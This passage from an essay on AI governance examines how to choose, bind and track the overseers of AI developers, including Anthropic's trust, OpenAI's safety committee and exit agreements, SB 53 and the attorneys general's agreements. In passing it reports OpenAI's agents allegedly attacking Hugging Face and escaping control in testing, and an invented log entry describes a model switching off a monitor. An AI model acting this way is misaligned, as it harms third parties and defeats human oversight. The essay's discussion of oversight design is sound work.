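The trustees were also slow to appoint a majority of the board. TIME reported that they would be able to choose three of the five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic didn't announce until April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust were a majority. It didn't identify in the announcement which four of the seven these were. Commenters on Stein-Perlman's post suspected that this majority, which was supposed to check management, included Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The trustees had left her in a seat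 they controlled.

### The trustees in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its commitments on handling dangerous capabilities. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the current, less strict version, Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has a clear lead over competitors in highly capable models, but says it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

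The trustees are unlikely to face a much clearer test under pressure than the company giving up a costly promise shortly before selling shares. The board must consult them about changes to the policy, and the three then in office were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, who had joined five weeks earlier. The published policy shows the outcome but not what any of them advised. They may have agreed that a promise to pause alone would do little good while rivals continued. They may also have objected and lost, or persuaded the board to keep more of the old policy than it wanted to.

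Three days later, at the height of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump ordered an end to the company's government contracts. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and might have been a useful adviser, but the public record doesn't show what he or the other trustees did. Even if they strongly supported refusing the Pentagon's terms, that would be little evidence that they would defy management, because the chief executive wanted to refuse too.

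Trustees normally give their advice in private, so their silence isn't evidence of weakness or of quiet resistance. An observer who thought in January that each trustee had a 30% chance of being firm should therefore still think so. Cuéllar's later move into management doesn't settle whether he was firm, because we don't know whether he had opposed the executives before he joined them.

In April, according to Signal and Syntax, Anthropic gave the trustees the right to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trustees may have bargained for this after the February change, or the executives may have offered it.

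Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also contains a rule that could test how the company's trustees and board act under pressure. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and then send it to the trustees. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risk because other developers' models are already dangerous, the trustees and the board must both explicitly approve the report.

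A trustee who, like Arthur Burns, doubts that refusing would achieve anything will find that argument very tempting. It would be useful to know whether the trustees ever withhold approval, and whether Anthropic would say so. Outsiders also may not learn about a decision until long after it mattered, because Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model.

### Leaving OpenAI

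Safety staff have less formal power than trustees, and management can dismiss them. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, left the company in the same week. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had "a lot more to do", according to TIME. By the end of the month Leike had joined Anthropic.

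John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, then took charge of alignment research. In August he too left for Anthropic, but he wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to supporting the work. He and Leike had led similar research and chosen the same new employer, so an observer who hadn't read their farewells couldn't have told from their careers that only Leike was protesting.

People's backgrounds didn't predict who would stay, either. Sutskever, Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba were all technical researchers who helped found OpenAI. Sutskever and Schulman left in 2024, while Zaremba stayed and now leads the OpenAI Foundation's grants for AI resilience. Stated views didn't predict it much better, since Altman himself agreed publicly that the company should do more on safety.

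Other safety leaders left their roles for reasons that are harder to interpret. In July 2024 Aleksander Madry, who ran the team that assessed catastrophic risks, moved to a different research project inside OpenAI. That could have been a promotion or a polite removal. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October, saying he wanted to publish more freely. He had also been one of the nine who resigned from Axon's board. Two resignations in three years might mean that he is unusually willing to resign, or that he had good alternatives both times.

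In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems also announced that he was leaving, days before the company's models attacked Hugging Face (Not For Private Gain, 2026), so he can't have been reacting to the attack. He might have been worried by the earlier incidents in May and June, but the date alone is no evidence that he was.

### Whether resigning shows firmness

A resignation is good evidence of firmness only if it involved a sacrifice. Leike gave up an important post, but a researcher of his reputation could expect several offers. Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk. He worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence in how it would handle very advanced AI. He refused to sign an exit agreement restricting criticism, although he believed that refusing would lose him shares worth most of his family's wealth. An appointer looking for someone who will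 put duty ahead of money is unlikely to find a clearer track record.

How to judge a resignation also depends on what else the person could have done. An employee who has argued for months and can't stop a release may have no stronger protest than leaving. A director or committee member gives up a vote by resigning, and if she leaves before an important one, she may be avoiding the confrontation her job required. She would show more firmness by voting no, explaining why, and making the company remove her.

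People who stay are even harder to judge. Some stay because they don't mind what the company is doing, and others because they think they can do more good inside. Axon's board influenced the company for years, which it could not have done if its members had resigned the first time the company rejected their advice. But someone who just wanted to keep a well-paid job would also say she could do more good inside, and she might believe it.

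The economist Albert Hirschman described in 1970 what happens to an organisation when leaving is easy. The people who care most about its quality go first, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. We can put rough numbers on this using the earlier assumption that 30% of people are firm. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff and makes a decision that half of the firm ones and a tenth of the pliable ones resign over:

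firm staff who leave: 0.5 × 30 = 15

pliable staff who leave: 0.1 × 70 = 7

share of firm people among those who left: 15 / 22 ≈ 68%

share of firm people among those who stayed: 15 / 78 ≈ 19%

If the company hires 22 replacements from the original mix of people, the share of staff who are firm recovers only to about 22%. It would be lower if the resignations discouraged firm candidates from applying. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a public body or rival developer looking for firm overseers should interview people who have resigned, provided it checks what each of them gave up.

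When a safety leader is replaced, the effect on the company also depends on the successor and how much support that person gets. By September 2026 Saachi Jain headed safety systems at OpenAI, and she publicly explained why the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. She may be as firm as her predecessor or firmer. She probably also had an easier time persuading OpenAI's executives, because the Hugging Face attack two months earlier had given them a strong reason to avoid a second embarrassment.

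## Contracts and public records that hold appointees to their word

An appointer who can't tell whether a candidate is firm can still make it more expensive for her to give way, or easier for other people to notice. She can also make it costly for executives to ignore an overseer who refuses. People who care only about the consequences will keep a promise if

gain from breaking it < chance of detection × cost if detected

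Suppose a company would gain $50 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised, and outsiders have a one in ten chance of finding out. To be deterred, the company would have to expect to lose more than $500 million if caught. California's AI safety law, SB 53, caps fines at $1 million per violation, which wouldn't deter this company even if detection were certain. The company would have to fear something else, such as a court order or the loss of customers.

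### Four ways to pay for a promise

The 2023 paper that Sam Altman complained to Helen Toner about is mostly a guide to this problem. In *Decoding Intentions*, published by CSET, the Georgetown centre where she worked, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) discuss how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. They recommend costly signals, which are statements or actions that will cost the sender money, political support or reputation if she doesn't follow through. They describe four types:

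| Type | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if she breaks a public promise | A developer publicly commits to testing its models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever she does next | A developer builds an expensive testing facility |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | A developer keeps accounting for the chips in its data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but she can earn the money back | A developer invests in models whose workings people can understand, which may later prove easier to repair |

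A public promise constrains a company only if someone punishes it for breaking the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, and nine months later it still entered its share sale with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors may even have preferred the weaker commitment.

A sunk cost, by contrast, gives the sender no new reason to keep her word, because the money is gone either way. But people who don't mean what they say are less willing to spend the money in the first place, so spending it is some evidence of sincerity. Sunk costs therefore help an appointer choose the right person but, unlike tied hands, don't help control that person after the appointment.

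### Terms that bind the overseer

The simplest financial term is a ban on owning shares. Anthropic designed its trust to keep the trustees from having any financial interest in the company. The company and the trustees have to enforce this, and outsiders can check it only if the trustees publish their holdings. A ban can also be too narrow, because a trustee with no Anthropic shares could still own shares in a chip supplier that would be hurt if Anthropic slowed down, or in a rival that would benefit.

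An overseer with no financial stake also loses no money if the company causes a disaster. Deferred pay could change that. The company could put part of her fee in an account for five years, and she would forfeit it if an inquiry found that she had approved a model without reading the test results. British regulators already make banks defer part of their senior managers' bonuses. An outside body should hold the money and decide whether she forfeits it, because the company could use that power to punish an overseer who annoyed it.

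Recusal deals with interests that an overseer can't or won't give up. Paul Christiano has promised to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations at CAISI, and this promise binds him as a government official. The Commerce Department can discipline him for breaking it, and in some cases federal prosecutors could charge him. The federal conflict-of-interest law covers an official's own finances and those of any organisation he helps to direct. Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach, because he could commit one by informally advising a colleague.

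The OpenAI Foundation announced no matching recusal, so Christiano may be free to vote there on matters involving his other employer, such as how OpenAI should respond to a CAISI test. An overseer who can find a plausible conflict can also use recusal to avoid a vote she dreads. If two members of a five-person committee recuse themselves, two of the remaining three could be enough to approve a model.

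Limits on later employment address the temptation that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners. Federal law bars former officials from representing a new employer before the government on specific matters they handled, and prosecutors can charge violators. But the law doesn't usually stop them from taking the job, so a CAISI tester could go to work for a developer whose model she had just tested.

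For overseers inside a company, any limit on where they work next has to come from a contract. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from Anthropic's trust to its management within a year, so either the trust had no such limit or somebody waived it. California refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from working in their profession, so it may be safer to bind the company instead of the trustee. Anthropic could promise the trust not to hire any trustee for two years after she leaves, and the remaining trustees could sue if it did. But they might not want to sue over a friend's new job, and the promise wouldn't stop her from joining a rival.

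OpenAI already uses something similar for outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among the protocols for four organisations that assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI could ask the same of its directors.

### Terms that protect the overseer

A fixed term with removal protection binds the appointer, but the overseer usually has to enforce it herself by suing to keep her post. The Supreme Court has limited this protection at federal agencies, but a company can still write it into its charter. Under Delaware law, if a company's directors serve staggered terms, stockholders can remove a director only for cause unless the charter says otherwise.

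Even an overseer who is protected from removal has a reason to please her appointer if she wants another term. The European Central Bank addresses this by limiting executive board members to a single eight-year term. An AI developer could appoint an overseer for a trial year, followed by one long term that it can't renew. She would then have a reason to please the developer only in the first year, though the developer would learn little from that year if it was calm.

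Executives can also undermine an overseer who is protected from removal. They can send her documents late, keep her short of staff or leak unflattering stories about her, as Nixon's White House did to Arthur Burns. A contract that protects her post should therefore also give her a right to information and a budget.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth more than all their other savings. Company documents that Piper published a few days later also gave OpenAI wide powers to bar former employees from the occasional sales where they could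 turn that stake into cash.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper found Altman's signature on 2023 incorporation papers that contained powers to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as chief executives often do.

OpenAI didn't need to take back any equity for the threat to work. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, but people who were just as worried and had less money may have signed and said nothing. The agreements therefore made the track records of OpenAI's former staff less informative to anyone choosing overseers, because a person's silence could mean either that they had no concerns or that they had agreed not to voice them.

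Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the company had made the same promise in return. The letter is more useful to former employees than Altman's public apology because they could show it to a judge. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts had also discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

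Since January 2026, SB 53 has prohibited some contracts of this kind. A frontier developer may not prevent its safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it, or punish them for doing so. An employee can sue, and if she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

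The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. If a danger breaks no rule, the employee must have reason to think it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The protection doesn't cover going to a journalist. It probably doesn't cover independent directors and trustees either, because they aren't employees, and a director who reveals what happened in the boardroom may be breaching her duty of confidentiality.

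### The attorneys general's agreements

The most detailed set of promises about oversight at an AI developer dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities' assets, so they could have challenged the plan in court. They agreed not to object in return for about twenty commitments. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the change, still considered the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

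The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's terms. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so the attorney general would have to ask the court for an order. Members of the public are not parties to the agreement and can only urge him to act, as a coalition did when it asked him to review whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments (request published by Economic Security Project).

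| What OpenAI agreed to | Could an outsider detect a breach? | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | Hardly ever, because the breach would lie in their reasons | The attorneys general; the Foundation, by replacing company directors |
| The SSC has an approval right over the company's safety-related actions and can halt releases | Only through a leak, a lawsuit or a voluntary disclosure | The Foundation, under its contract with the company; the attorneys general |
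| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Yes, by comparing the lists of directors | The attorneys general |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | Yes, if no report appears; not if the report leaves out bad news | The attorneys general |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Partly, from announced hires | The Foundation's board, which has the last word; the attorneys general |
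| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, or a cut in its own rights | Usually not until the change itself becomes public | The attorneys general |

The first and most ambitious promise is that OpenAI's company directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security, though they may weigh them against other interests in other decisions. Yet a director who wants to release a worrying model can argue, quite possibly sincerely, that the mission needs the revenue, because OpenAI can't make AI benefit humanity if a less careful rival gets ahead. The rule would stop her from citing profit as an end in itself, but she could still vote the way a director seeking profit would. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI also hasn't explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions.

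The SSC's powers are more concrete. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The approval right depends on a separate contract between the company and the Foundation, which they have to send to the attorney general but don't have to publish. If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation would have to enforce the contract, but nine of the eleven Foundation directors who would decide whether to sue also sit on the company's board.

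The promise to appoint a second nonprofit-only director worked as intended because it set a number and a deadline that anyone could check. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Christiano's appointment met it about six weeks early. The wording was still open to argument. California's text calls for "at least one current" director besides the SSC's chair, which a strict reader might take to mean someone already on the board in 2025. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) simply require two directors, including the chair. OpenAI's critics accepted that Christiano counted.

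Checking whether the company has published an annual report is easy, but judging what the report omits is much harder. In The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, a scholar of nonprofit accountability noted that a public benefit corporation's board decides which benefits and harms to report. The agreement requires OpenAI to "demonstrate its progress", which a promotional brochure might satisfy.

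Under the agreement's clause on resources, if the company and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation needs to support its mission, the Foundation's board decides, and the company must provide it free of charge. The Foundation's directors can therefore get staff for the SSC even if the executives object. If the committee still has nobody to read test results for it, either the directors haven't insisted on staff or they have done so without disclosing it.

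Not For Private Gain reviewed twenty commitments in September 2026 and marked five as kept. It marked eight as "presumed compliant", often because no public evidence could confirm or contradict them. It counted the SSC's power to halt releases as kept based on Zico Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Without that lawsuit, the coalition would probably have marked this commitment as presumed compliant too.

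### When the attorney general looked inside

An attorney general can demand documents that outsiders can't see. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 while investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in November, and the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

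OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet decided who is right. But if the allegation is even partly true, an outsider with a right to regular meetings and timely information still struggled to find out what had happened.

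California sued under its unfair business practices and public nuisance laws. Both allow a court to order changes, and the first also allows penalties. Those laws apply to any company, so the state could have sued without the 2025 agreement. The state also named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, which makes the overseer answer for the conduct of the company it oversees. That could give the Foundation's directors a stronger reason to question the company's conduct in the future.

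Attorneys general also face pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI's commitments in 2025 included keeping its headquarters in the state. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued anyway, which is better evidence of his firmness than the agreement was. His successors may be less willing to risk such a large source of revenue.

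Promises to publish something specific are easier to enforce because anyone can check whether the document was published, without a leak or a subpoena. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

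### What a useful record would contain

An appointer would learn little from any of these contracts about how a particular overseer behaves, because they don't require anyone to publish who voted for what. The earlier illustrative figures, in which 30% of people are firm, show how much the names matter. Suppose five committee members vote independently, under pressure, on whether to delay a dangerous model, and a simple majority votes to delay it. An observer who knows only the result should put the chance that any given member is firm at about 45%. If the votes are public, the chance is 63% for each member who voted for the delay and 10% for each who voted against.

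The committee should also publish how the company responded, because a delay that nobody opposed reveals little. An entry in a decision log might look like this invented one:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release of Model K to customers, planned for 3 March |
| Who raised the concern | Safety staff, on 9 February |
| Request | On 12 February the committee asked for a four-week delay and new tests |
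| Reason | The model switched off a monitor in 6 of 200 trials |
| Company's position before the vote | Opposed; expected to lose $300 million in sales to a rival |
| Vote | 3–2 for delay (Ames, Boyd and Cruz for; Dunn and Ellis against) |
| Dissent | Dunn: customers won't have the tools that the model misused |
| Interests | Ellis runs a company that buys the developer's models; she did not recuse herself |
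| Company's response | Accepted; released the model on 31 March after a repair |
| Review | On 30 September, the committee reports what the new tests found and whether the repair held |

The company's position before the vote is the most useful line in the record, since it shows whether the members were under pressure and roughly how much. Somebody has to write it down at the time, because six months later executives who fought the delay may remember having supported it.

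The entry shouldn't make Dunn look weak just because she voted against the delay. If the new tests showed customers had never been at risk, she was right, and her published reason would be evidence of competence. A log that listed only votes would reward members for opposing everything.

Executives and overseers could still manipulate such a log. Executives might settle matters by telephone so that no formal request appears. A log of formal requests would also have missed the many delays the SSC caused just by asking for more data. A committee might request trivial delays to look vigilant. The log should therefore include informal requests that changed a release date, and the total number of models the committee reviewed. An outside auditor could compare the log with the company's release schedule.

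In November 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A log would show whether the SSC asked for each step, approved it afterwards, or only heard about it.

Good records are of little use if the person reading them wants a compliant overseer. A chief executive could use the log to identify which overseers to remove. Somebody outside the company should therefore decide on reappointment. At OpenAI, the Foundation could let its directors who don't sit on the company's board choose the SSC's members, though there are only two such directors and both are on the committee. Anthropic's trustees already elect their successors, and could stop consulting the company about whether to keep a sitting trustee. An outside body could also nominate candidates, but its members would need the same scrutiny as the overseers.

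### Performing for an audience

The main objection to publishing all this is that overseers would start speaking to impress readers. The US Federal Reserve unintentionally created a way to test this. Its staff had taped the interest-rate committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged that transcripts existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew outsiders would read it.

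Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to record when members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposals. Members did so less often after 1993, which Meade and Stasavage attribute to members' concern for their reputations. A member who challenges a respected chairman and turns out to be wrong loses little if the discussion stays private, but may look foolish to future employers and historians if the transcript is published.

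Greenspan's prestige was also growing in the 1990s, which may have made members more deferential anyway. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) accounted for this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by comparing new members with experienced ones, who had less need to prove themselves. New members responded more strongly to publication. They came better prepared and cited more figures, but took less part in policy debate. The three economists thought the better preparation mattered more.

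Losing disagreement would be more serious for a safety committee than it was for the Fed. A member needs to be able to raise a half-formed worry about a test result, even if it turns out to be wrong. If she waits until she is certain, the company may already be selling the model by then.

But the Fed had been publishing its members' votes long before 1993, and the change that year was to make their discussions public. Votes and discussions don't need the same treatment. Chinese companies have to disclose independent directors' votes, and Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters there later gained board seats. A committee could publish votes and short written reasons within weeks and keep the discussion private for several years. After five years, most overseers of AI developers will have left their posts, so appointers would learn little of use from the discussion, but they would already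 have the votes.

Publishing votes could still distort them. A member who wants to impress safety researchers might vote to delay a harmless model, and one who hopes to join another company's board might vote to release a dangerous one. Publishing members' reasons makes this somewhat harder, because specialists can check them against the test results. Members could also agree on a compromise beforehand and vote unanimously, which would hide their differences. To discourage that, each member could give the committee's secretary a written opinion before the discussion begins, to be released with the transcript.

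Some details would have to stay secret for longer. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner acknowledge that transparency can conflict with privacy and security, and a log entry that explained exactly how a model had escaped its test environment might help somebody repeat the escape. But the company can always find a security reason to remove an embarrassing line, so somebody outside the company should make the redactions, and the published entry should mark them.
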